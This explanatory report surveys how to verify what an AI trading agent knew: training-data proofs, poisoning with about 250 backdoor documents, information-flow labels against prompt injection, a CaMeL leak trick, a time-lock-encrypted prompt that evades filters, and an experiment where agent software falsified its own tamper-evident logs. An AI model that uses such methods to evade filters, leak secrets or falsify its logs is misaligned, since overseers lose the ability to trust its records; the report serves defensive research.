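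The bank wants proof that a document was absent, but such a proof has two limitations. The practical version of the system relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or modify that program. The check also compares exact text, so a news story that paraphrased the memo would not match.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs or requiring trust in the developer or the hardware. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the original training for logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. It presents trusted hardware as the alternative with acceptable overhead, though *OVIG* (2026) cautions that AI programs on such hardware can still be open to attack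 through the processor or the host machine.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how a finished model performs, which is easier than proving how the developer trained it. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing a fingerprint that rules out swapping them later. The auditor chooses the test text only after that. In the prototype, proving the main operations took about a minute for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The proof does not directly show what was in the training data, but the auditor can use it to obtain the model's loss on a chosen text. Once the bid was public, the regulator could submit the deal memo as that text. A suspiciously low loss would suggest that the model had memorised the memo, but a high loss would not show that the memo was absent from the training data.

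### What a complete record can miss

An auditor who had all the training documents, and proof that the developer used no others, could still find it hard to tell what the model had learned from them.

Models can piece together facts that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example named it and the prompt did not repeat the distances. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. It was unreliable, especially in smaller models. But it means that a model could infer the bid from the "Project Heron" calendar entry and the list of code names, even if they were far apart in the training data. A filter that checks one document at a time would pass both.

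Models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. No one reading the numbers could have found the preference in them. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the explanation holds there. In the meantime, a provenance record for machine-written data ought to include which model wrote it and with what instructions.

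A very small amount of data can implant a behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens, including documents designed to create a backdoor. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. An auditor who samples 1% of the data would probably see two or three of them and might not recognise them as harmful. The sampling checks of Choi and colleagues would not help either, because a developer who was unaware of the attack would declare the poisoned documents honestly. A full record of the training data is still useful after someone discovers the attack, because it shows which other models were trained on the same documents.

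### Models that stop at a date

Models trained only on text up to a fixed date are the clearest test of a training barrier. The filter uses each document's date instead of a classifier's judgement of its topic, and an auditor can check the barrier by asking the model about later events.

Financial researchers build such models to avoid look-ahead bias, where information that nobody had at the time distorts a backtest. A current model given news from January 2020 might favour vaccine makers because its training covered the pandemic that followed. Nobody could repeat its profits with real money. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites studies that found the bias even in models told to ignore later events. Masking identifying details in the news reduces the bias but can also remove some of the meaning.

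*DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models of 1.3 billion weights, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. It tests for leaks by measuring each model's perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly, on text from different periods. The trend in perplexity reversed at each model's cutoff, which is good evidence that little later text got in. But one leaked memo would hardly change perplexity averaged over many documents, so the test can confirm that a cutoff holds in general but can't rule out that a model saw a particular secret.

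Researchers can also run the same backtest with a date-limited model and an ordinary one. If the ordinary model earns much more, it may be benefiting from later knowledge, or it may simply be a better model. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found only modest look-ahead bias when models predicted share returns from financial news, but hindsight might help a model much more with events as memorable as takeovers.

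The cutoff has to cover fine-tuning as well. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose training and fine-tuning both used only text available by 1999. If its developers had used examples written by a modern chatbot to teach it to follow instructions, those examples could have introduced later knowledge. Dates on documents can mislead too, since a web page from 2012 may contain a paragraph added in 2015.

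Date-limited models are expensive to make, because each cutoff requires a new training run, and the existing ones are much too small to run the bank's agent. For the purchase itself, the bank doesn't need one, because an ordinary model's training dates are enough. A court order on rent-setting software uses a looser version of the same idea, requiring private data used for training to be at least 12 months old. The bank should not rely on the "knowledge cutoff" that a developer advertises, because that date usually describes the main body of training text, and the developer may have kept fine-tuning the model for months afterwards. The bank needs the date when the weights of the model that placed the order were last changed.

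## Barriers at run time: labels that follow the data

The bank also has to keep the bid out of the agent's context. File permissions stop the agent from opening the deal memo, but not from reading a summary of it that another agent left in a shared folder. Information-flow control closes this gap by attaching a label to each piece of data and passing the label on to anything that software derives from it.

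Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the method in three steps. The software labels every item an agent takes in. It gives anything derived from several items the strictest combination of their labels. Before each tool call, a program called a policy engine checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

### Who may read the reply

In Microsoft's example, a user called Alex asks an agent to deal with some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco. Only people who could read both sources may read the reply, so its label is the overlap of theirs:

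{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't send the reply to Marco unless Alex approves it. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the overlap would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out automatically. The policy engine doesn't examine the wording, so it would also stop a reply that thanked Marco for his patience and didn't mention sales.

Labels can also record how far data is trusted, and anything derived from an untrusted source is also labeled untrusted. These labels protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent obeys them. Most research on labels for agents is about this threat. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if all the data that influenced the decision is trusted, and it may send data only to people who are allowed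 to read it.

### How FIDES hides data from the planner

With these rules alone, an agent that reads one untrusted email cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, avoids this by hiding the email from the planner, the language model that chooses the actions. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague, the planner can pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading them.

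When a task requires a model to read the text, FIDES gives it to a quarantined model, a separate language model with no tools, and puts the answer in another hidden variable. The planner can also require a constrained answer, such as yes or no. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the emails contains a meeting request. The quarantined model answers yes, and the planner reads that one word. The planner then has the quarantined model extract the date and the guests into a hidden variable, which it passes to the calendar tool. Whoever wrote the email can influence the planner's decision by at most one bit, though they can still get false details into the calendar.

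Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt injections. The table gives their results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The basic agent reads everything directly. The attack count excludes cases the benchmark misjudged, and the percentages are the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
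|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, label checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50% under the same checks, an 8-point lead that grew to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that was better at working with hidden variables.

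The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so the team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling a real mailbox would have to decide what to trust without knowing where the attacks will come from. The experiments also left out constrained answers, so they don't show how safe those are.

### Why secrets get a weaker guarantee

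The rule for consequential actions applies to both the decision to act and the data used in the action. The label on the decision combines the labels of everything the planner has read. If the action goes ahead, untrusted data had no part in choosing it, except through one-bit answers, which are deliberately allowed. This is noninterference, with untrusted data in place of secret data. Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for its one fixed agent loop.

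The rule for secrets covers only the data being sent. It stops an agent from copying the deal memo into a message to an outsider, but the agent can still reveal the secret through its choice of actions. After reading the memo, it might call a weather service if there is a bid and a clock service if there isn't. The calls contain nothing from the memo, yet anyone who can see which service it called learns whether there is a bid.

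Costa and colleagues prove that their method satisfies a property called explicit secrecy. For any given sequence of tool calls, the secret doesn't affect the results an outsider can see, but the outsider may still learn something from which sequence the agent chose. A stricter property, full noninterference, would in effect bar the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had used one that might return secrets, which the team considered too restrictive for a general assistant. Their model also leaves out side channels such as timing.

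The weaker guarantee suits the bank poorly, because it doesn't cover choices such as whether to place an order. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter policies, which limit the label on the decision to call a tool as well as the label on each piece of data passed to it. With such a policy, the bank could refuse any order if the agent had read something that the trading desk may not see. This rule would make a general assistant almost useless, but it would hardly hinder a trading agent, which has no legitimate need for the merger desk's data.

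### CaMeL and machine-checked agents

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also separates a planner from a quarantined model, but its planner writes the whole plan as a program. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the planner is a privileged model that turns the user's request into Python code, and the quarantined model handles the untrusted data. Ordinary software tracks which values depend on which others and checks the security policies at each tool call.

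According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES planner can choose to read a hidden variable and accept tighter limits on its later actions. CaMeL is therefore better suited to tasks whose steps are known from the start. A fixed plan is a strong defence because an attacker can't make the agent send money if the program has no step for sending money. Garby and colleagues estimate that a fixed plan alone defeats 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests.

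*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance when they reran the banking tests with GPT-5.2. CaMeL succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and in 18 with them on.

They also found leaks in CaMeL, the system described earlier whose retry loop could give away a secret one bit at a time. Another leak needs only a few lines of code. A program starts with two public variables, A and B, both set to true. If a customer's balance is above a threshold, it sets A to false. If A is still true, it then sets B to false. It sends an email if B is true. When the balance is high, A becomes false and gets a secret label, and the program skips the line that would have changed B. B stays true and keeps its public label, so CaMeL allows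 the email, which reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL labels only the assignments that a program carries out, and this leak comes from one that the program skipped. Computer scientists have known of this trick since the 1970s.

Proofs can rule out such mistakes. Garby and colleagues proved a noninterference theorem that covers agents that write and run new code as they go, and the interpreter they verified is the same program that calls the language model. Their test agent, Randori, rehearses its plan in an artificial environment before running it on real data. The plan may also endorse specific untrusted data, or relabel it as trusted, but the agent must decide this before reading any of the data. They also prove that endorsement cannot cause a secret to leak.

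With label checks always on, Randori succeeded in 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had told the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the payment, but it would also have failed at legitimate tasks of this kind. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement reduced the successful runs from 36 to 30.

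A machine-checked proof covers only what is in the formal model. *PerMIT* (2026) presents machine-checked theorems about protecting an agent's long-term memory from untrusted data. It does not machine-check that the formal model matches the system defined in the paper, and it proves some cases, such as certain writes to memory after an aborted operation, only by hand.

### Prototypes in working software

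Microsoft has added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and to its framework for building agents. GitHub's server can now label what it returns. It labels files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds is not allowed to post in public, which blocks a known attack where someone uses a public bug report to ask the agent to reveal private code. The checks in Copilot CLI don't yet cover every tool.

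Developers can add other services through a gateway, but they have to write or choose a rule for each tool and specify how labels pass through it. These separate rules can express more than a simple ranking of labels, but, as *SPA* (2026) notes, the guarantee then depends on each rule being correct and complete.

The command line is harder to control, because nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs each command in a sealed environment and records which files it opens and which sites it contacts. The system holds back changes to files until it has checked the labels. It checks each network request before sending it, because it can't take the request back afterward. Even a request to read a web page can disclose a secret in the address. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so an agent that opens a file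 later inherits the restrictions.

Labels are easily lost when data leaves the system and comes back. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a user in for a flight and later emails the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may include the passport number that the agent gave the airline. The paper's system, GAAP, records the data sent to each outside service and labels the service's later replies accordingly. A bank would need something similar if its agents kept notes with an outside vendor.

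### When the labels spread to everything

Language models make it hard to keep labels narrow. Any word in the context may influence any word of the output, so the only safe label for an output is the combination of the labels on everything in the context. DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026) calls the result "taint explosion". Suppose one of the bank's agents reads the merger desk's calendar to book a meeting room. From then on, only the merger desk may read anything the agent writes in that conversation, even if it has nothing to do with the calendar. If the agent saves a note, the restriction follows the note into later sessions.

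Labels spread through ordinary software too. Flowsh treats a file as fully read if a command opens it, and it gives everything from one website the same label, even on a site such as GitHub where thousands of people post. Kim and colleagues chose to be cautious, but a bank that applied the same rules everywhere could end up with most of its documents restricted to the merger desk. Employees would have good reason to look for ways around the system.

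One remedy is to use more permissive labels. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that finds which messages in the context influenced a reply, then has the model write the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply is about as good, and it needs only those messages' labels because the model can't copy from the ones that were removed. But the removed messages may have affected which ones the method kept, so a little information from them could still reach the new reply.

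Another remedy is to measure how much each passage influenced the output and drop the labels of those that had very little influence. The score of Štorek and colleagues, described earlier, is designed for this. DAPLab, the research group behind it, reports that the score misses almost no harmful flows. Combined with a small language model that reviews the flagged passages, it does at least as well as GPT-5.5 acting as a judge, for as little as 1/81 of the token cost. Scores calculated on a small model also work for models up to 200 times larger, so a bank might be able to use the method on a rented model whose weights it can't see. *Sightline* (2026) extends the idea by tracing attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words. If no path of attention leads from a passage to an output, small changes to the passage can't affect that output.

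These methods make sense for stopping prompt injections, which must strongly influence the output to work. In the hiring example, the hidden instruction scored far higher than the ordinary background text. The methods are less suitable for the bid, because a secret with a yes-or-no answer can leak through a slight change in the output. A threshold high enough to ignore background text might also let through the one hint that mattered, so a low score can't replace a barrier.

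### Asking a person

The software can also ask a person to approve any action that the labels don't permit. Many agents without labels already ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies, which compared only how many tasks agents completed, measured the drawback of labels but missed a key benefit: people have to approve fewer actions. They counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent needed about 48 approvals, the same agent with labels needed 32, and FIDES needed 19.

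Their own agent, Prudentia, knows the policies and plans around them. It completed 59% of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the basic agent. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but one mistaken endorsement then lets an attacker influence all ten.

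Flowsh requests approval even less often. Kim and colleagues compared it with a loosely restricted environment that requests approval for every action it can't guarantee to be safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on the office work and 9.7 points lower on the command-line tasks.

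Fewer permission requests should help people take each one seriously. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as they accumulate. But the experiments on approvals don't test human judgement. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve the harmless actions and stop the attacks.

At the bank, asking for approval can itself leak information. If the software asks a trader to approve an order because the agent has read something from the merger desk, the trader learns that the merger desk has material connected with that order. The request would have to go to someone already allowed to know about the bid.

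### Judging the source or judging the content

Unlike a label, a content filter reads the text and tries to judge whether it is harmful, usually with a classifier or another language model. It can let a harmless web page through, whereas a rule based on source would restrict every web page. But attackers can keep rewording a prompt until the filter misses it. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that tested defences of this general kind. Every attempt got past a combination of two that train models to resist injected instructions, and the study broke 12 others with similar ease.

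In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that better filters cannot always solve this problem. For some language models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

A toy version starts with the number 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but they can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. In a real puzzle, the primes are too large for anyone else to find and the number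 of squarings is enormous.

The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its answer as the key to encrypt a harmful instruction. With some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random bits. A simple language model then writes an innocent-looking prompt, using these bits in place of the random numbers that normally help choose each word. The target model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from any other that the simple model might write.

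This main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that nobody can solve much faster even with many computers working in parallel. Quantum computers could break the puzzles based on squaring, but cryptographers have built others that may resist them. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem with more standard assumptions, in which the attack defeats any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation. In those versions, the attacker either shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key.

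The theorem proves only that such models can exist, and current models may not be among them. The model in the proof was designed to look for hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. A filter may still catch most of the prompts that real attackers write. The main theorem also would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but then someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

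The theorem doesn't affect rules based on source, because they don't depend on telling harmful text from innocent text. A disguised prompt on a web page gets the same untrusted label as text from any other web page. The model might decode the prompt and try to make a payment, but the policy engine would block it. The theorem becomes relevant again if a company lets a classifier upgrade documents from untrusted to trusted, a possibility Costa and colleagues mention, because an attacker would then only have to fool the classifier.

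Source rules also don't protect against a source that the system trusts by mistake. FIDES and CaMeL trust the user, but the theorem also applies to a user who writes the harmful prompt. GAAP trusts neither the user's prompt nor the model. In tests by Stanley and colleagues, it blocked every attempt to disclose private data and reduced task success by at most 10%, but it doesn't stop other kinds of harmful actions.

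The bank faces the same choice when it checks documents for signs of the bid. A filter that reads research notes could miss a hint that an analyst had disguised. A label on the merger desk's files carries over to every copy and summary the bank's software makes from them, however it is worded, but not to something the analyst heard over lunch and typed from memory.

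## Input logs: reconstructing what the model knew

Because barriers can fail, the bank also needs a record of what the agent received before it bought the rival's shares.

### What the log must hold

An agent has many parts that change separately, including its weights, prompts, tools and documents. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) points out in *NovaFabric* that any of them could have caused a disputed decision, and that records of one part cannot rule out the others. To reconstruct the purchase, an auditor would need at least these items.

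| Item | What the bank should log | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights and the date they last changed | Whether training ended before the bid |
| Full context | Every word the model received, in order | Whether a trader mentioned the deal |
| Retrieved documents | The text as it stood that day | Whether a later edit removed a hint |
| Tool calls and results | Each request, its details and the reply | Whether a calendar lookup returned the meeting |
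| Memory | The agent's saved notes before the decision, and their sources | Whether an old note contained the bid |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness the software allowed in the choice of words | How likely the agent was to place this order |
| Times | When each item arrived and when the order left | Whether a document arrived before the order |

Suppose the bank saves space by logging the names of retrieved documents instead of their text. The log shows that the search program gave the agent a research note on the rival's industry at 09:12, and that the agent placed its order at 09:14. An analyst revised the note a week later, and the document store kept only the revised version, which doesn't mention a takeover. The earlier version might have mentioned one, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent had read about the bid, even if the rest of the log is perfect.

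*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) would classify the bank's claim that the agent didn't know about the bid as undecidable, because it is too vague. The bank and the auditor should first agree on the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed, who writes them, and a rule for deciding the claim. The bank could claim instead that nothing from the merger desk, or derived from its files, entered the agent's context between two given dates. A single such item would contradict this claim, even if other records were missing. To support it, the auditor would need evidence that the log covers every input.

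A missing record doesn't prove a violation. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent sends an email that needed a person's approval, but a storage migration has destroyed the approval log for that hour. Zhao argues that an auditor should not report the email as unapproved, because the approval may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

Even software built for this purpose leaves gaps. In tests, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder captured every expected call to a model or a supported tool, but only about 65% of all the evidence the test scenarios required.

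### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

Once the regulator's letter arrives, the bank has a motive to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry changes its hash and every later one.

A toy hash chain has three log entries, stored as the numbers 12, 45 and 30. The software starts with a hash of 1. For each entry, it multiplies the last hash by 31, adds the entry, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The hashes are 43, 20 and 68. If someone later changes the 45 to 46, the hashes become 43, 21 and 2. Other entries that give the same hashes are easy to find in this toy version, but nobody knows a practical way to find them with a real hash function. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that also numbers its entries. To check it, a program recomputes the whole chain and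 reports the first break.

Someone with full control of the log could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. *aiAuthZ* notes that only a copy of a hash kept somewhere else would reveal this. Cutting off the end of a log is even easier. In the toy version, deleting the last entry leaves 43 and 20, which is still a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a system for filtering what AI assistants see of a shared screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a shortened or even empty log.

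The bank could deal with both problems by sending its latest hash to the regulator every evening, but it could still edit a day's entries before sending that day's hash.

### Finding what the log left out

A hash chain can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made the software that runs a coding agent falsify its own log as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The log's hash chain passed its check all 28 times. In all 16 agent frameworks the team examined, only the software running the agent wrote the log.

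Logs can have gaps even if nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs and mixed the altered copies with the originals. The best of three AI readers flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

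A second record, which the agent's software couldn't change, worked much better. The test environment logged the traffic between the software and the model, and a program compared this with the agent's own log. On a new set of runs, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Zhao gives a short proof that some independent evidence is necessary. If the audited party writes all the records, it can leave out a violation, and the auditor will read the same records as if none had occurred. No reliable rule could therefore clear that party, even if it had done nothing wrong.

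This method suits the bank well, because any information the agent gets while in use has to reach the model in a request. A single recorder just in front of the model would capture prompts, retrieved documents, tool results and memory. The bank could have staff who don't run the agent control the recorder. The recorder would miss anything an outside supplier adds on its servers, such as hidden instructions or web search results, though the supplier's records might fill that gap. In one set of runs in *Hearsay*, the model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the second record exactly.

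### Attesting which model ran

The log might name one model when the bank ran another. An ordinary digital signature doesn't rule this out, because whoever holds the key can sign a false record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check would detect it.

Trusted hardware can hold the signing key where the bank cannot read it. The processor hashes the program it has loaded, and that program runs the model and hashes the weights, the input and the output. The processor then signs all these hashes with the key. An auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hashes with the log. If the bank had swapped the weights or deleted the research note from the logged context, the hashes would not match. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites a system that uses protected virtual machines and graphics processors in the cloud to issue a signed record of this kind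 for each action an agent takes.

The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer to guard its keys, and the chip to withstand attacks by anyone with physical access. Someone also has to inspect the program, because the signature shows which program ran but not whether it hashes its inputs correctly. If the bank rents the model, the supplier has to publish a hash of the weights and the date it last changed them. The signature covers only runs on that hardware, so the bank could place orders through an agent running elsewhere unless its trading system rejected orders without a valid signature.

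### Rerunning the decision without the document

If the log shows that a hint of the bid reached the agent, the regulator will want to know whether it affected the decision. An auditor can test this with counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the logged decision with one input removed or changed. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats this as the reference standard for whether a piece of information influenced an answer. The auditor has to run the model itself, because its stored replies only show how it responded to the original inputs.

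Rerunning a whole task with a changed input takes a lot of compute, and *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method keeps the earlier steps fixed and changes only what the model sees at one decision. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a similar test, which deletes one of a search agent's ten search results and reruns the agent from that step onward.

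The agent's choices are partly random, so the auditor needs many reruns. Suppose the agent buys the rival's shares in 84 of 200 reruns with the research note (42%) and in 52 of 200 without it (26%). The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 25, so the note very probably made the purchase more likely. With only 20 reruns of each kind, 8 purchases with the note and 5 without it would give an interval from −14 to 44, so the note might have had no effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that compares outcomes in this way and reports a confidence interval for every effect.

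One rerun of each kind would be useless here, because the two decisions would differ 46% of the time with purchase rates of 42% and 26%, and 49% of the time if the note had no effect and both rates were 42%. A single rerun can be informative when an input has a strong effect. In *Did the Model Use That?*, one extra answer without a user's suggestion gave the same verdict as four such answers about 97% of the time, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the one answer was among the four.

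Replay measures the agent's tendencies but can't show what caused one particular purchase. If the rates of 42% and 26% are exact, there is at least a 38% chance (16/42) that the agent would not have made this purchase without the note, and the chance could be much higher.

Suppose the agent buys in 42% of reruns whether or not it has the note. With 200 reruns of each kind, the interval for the difference still runs from about −10 to 10 points. Narrowing it to one point either way would take almost 19,000 reruns of each kind.

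Even a precise result would not prove that the agent ignored the note. The context might also contain an email that reveals the bid, so the agent could still learn of the bid if only one of the two were removed. An auditor would have to test combinations of documents, and ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations. The note may also have changed the size of the order, which a count of purchases would not show.

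The note may instead have influenced the agent earlier. If the agent read it on Monday, saved a reminder to watch the company, and bought the shares on Wednesday, a replay of Wednesday's decision without the note would still include the reminder. Shah observes that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one where it acts. The auditor could rerun everything from Monday, but the agent might then make searches whose results aren't in the log. Some inputs, such as standing instructions or the earlier conversation, are also hard to remove without changing the task.

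### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires less detailed logs than this. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition in public places. Those logs must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data that led to a match, but they don't have to include inputs that didn't lead to one.

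Article 19 requires the providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

None of these duties applies yet. An EU regulation of July 2026 sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules would cover a bank's system for scoring loan applicants, but probably not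 its trading agent.

Zhao criticizes Article 12 for not specifying which records would settle a given claim. Technical standards may be more specific. In September 2026, the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A separate draft internet standard for agents lists seven minimum items for an audit record. According to Zhao, these include the action requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. The bank could meet that minimum by logging that its agent placed an order, without logging which shares it bought.

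The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents recommends much more, though it has no legal force. Under its auditability principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions. Developers should log inputs, tool calls and their details, outputs and reasoning, including how retrieved information affected a decision. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs against tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the agents' logs consistent. Consistent logs would help the regulator trace a summary from the merger desk's agent to the trading agent.

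### Privacy and storage

A complete log can undermine the barrier it is supposed to check. If the bank also logs the merger desk's agent, that log will contain the bid, and an engineer who can search all the logs will be able to read it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off at AI companies, where access to logs and other technical records gives auditors better evidence but increases the security risk. The options it discusses include tiered access, secure "clean rooms", and access that expires.

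As another safeguard, *Agent Flight Recorder* describes encrypting the contents of every entry and disclosing entries to an auditor one at a time. With the method in *aiAuthZ*, a company can erase old contents without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers a fingerprint of the contents instead of the encrypted text. After that, the log would still prove what the agent decided, but nobody could reconstruct what the agent knew. *PerceptFence* has the same drawback because it avoids storing raw text. The bank would therefore have to keep the full context for as long as a regulator might ask about a trade, which could be much longer than six months.

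Storing the text would be cheap. Suppose the agent makes 20,000 requests a day, each with 100,000 tokens of context. At about four bytes per token, that is 8 gigabytes a day, or 2 terabytes over 250 trading days. Much of this would be repeated text, which the bank could avoid by storing each document once and logging its hash. But the logging software may be too slow. In a test with 314 machines, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system lost no records but accepted only about 62 a second, and the slowest 1% took at least about 27 seconds.

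Keeping the old model available may be harder. If the bank rents the model and the supplier retires that version, the log can still show what the agent received, but nobody can rerun the decision.

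## Tool access: what it adds to a model and to an audit

Much of the information in the bank's log would be there only because the agent used a tool to request it. A tool is a channel, but it can also let the agent do things the model could not do alone, and an audit has to cover both.

### Facts, computation and memory

Search brings in new facts, so it can raise the upper limit on what the agent's orders reveal about the bid. Running code in a sealed environment can't raise that limit, because the program works only on data the agent already has, but it can help the agent get closer to it. If someone has been quietly buying the rival's shares, a model reading thousands of rows of prices and volumes may miss the pattern, while a ten-line program would find it. If the program can open shared folders or reach the network, it is also a search tool.

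*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much running code helps a model solve maths problems written in words. Codex, an early OpenAI model, either worked out the answer in text or wrote a short program, which ordinary software then ran. Writing programs raised its score from about 66% to 72%. When the problems were changed to use much larger numbers, it got about 61% right with a program and less than 25% without one. Codex often chose the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong. Current models are much better at arithmetic, so an auditor would have to measure the gap again for each one.

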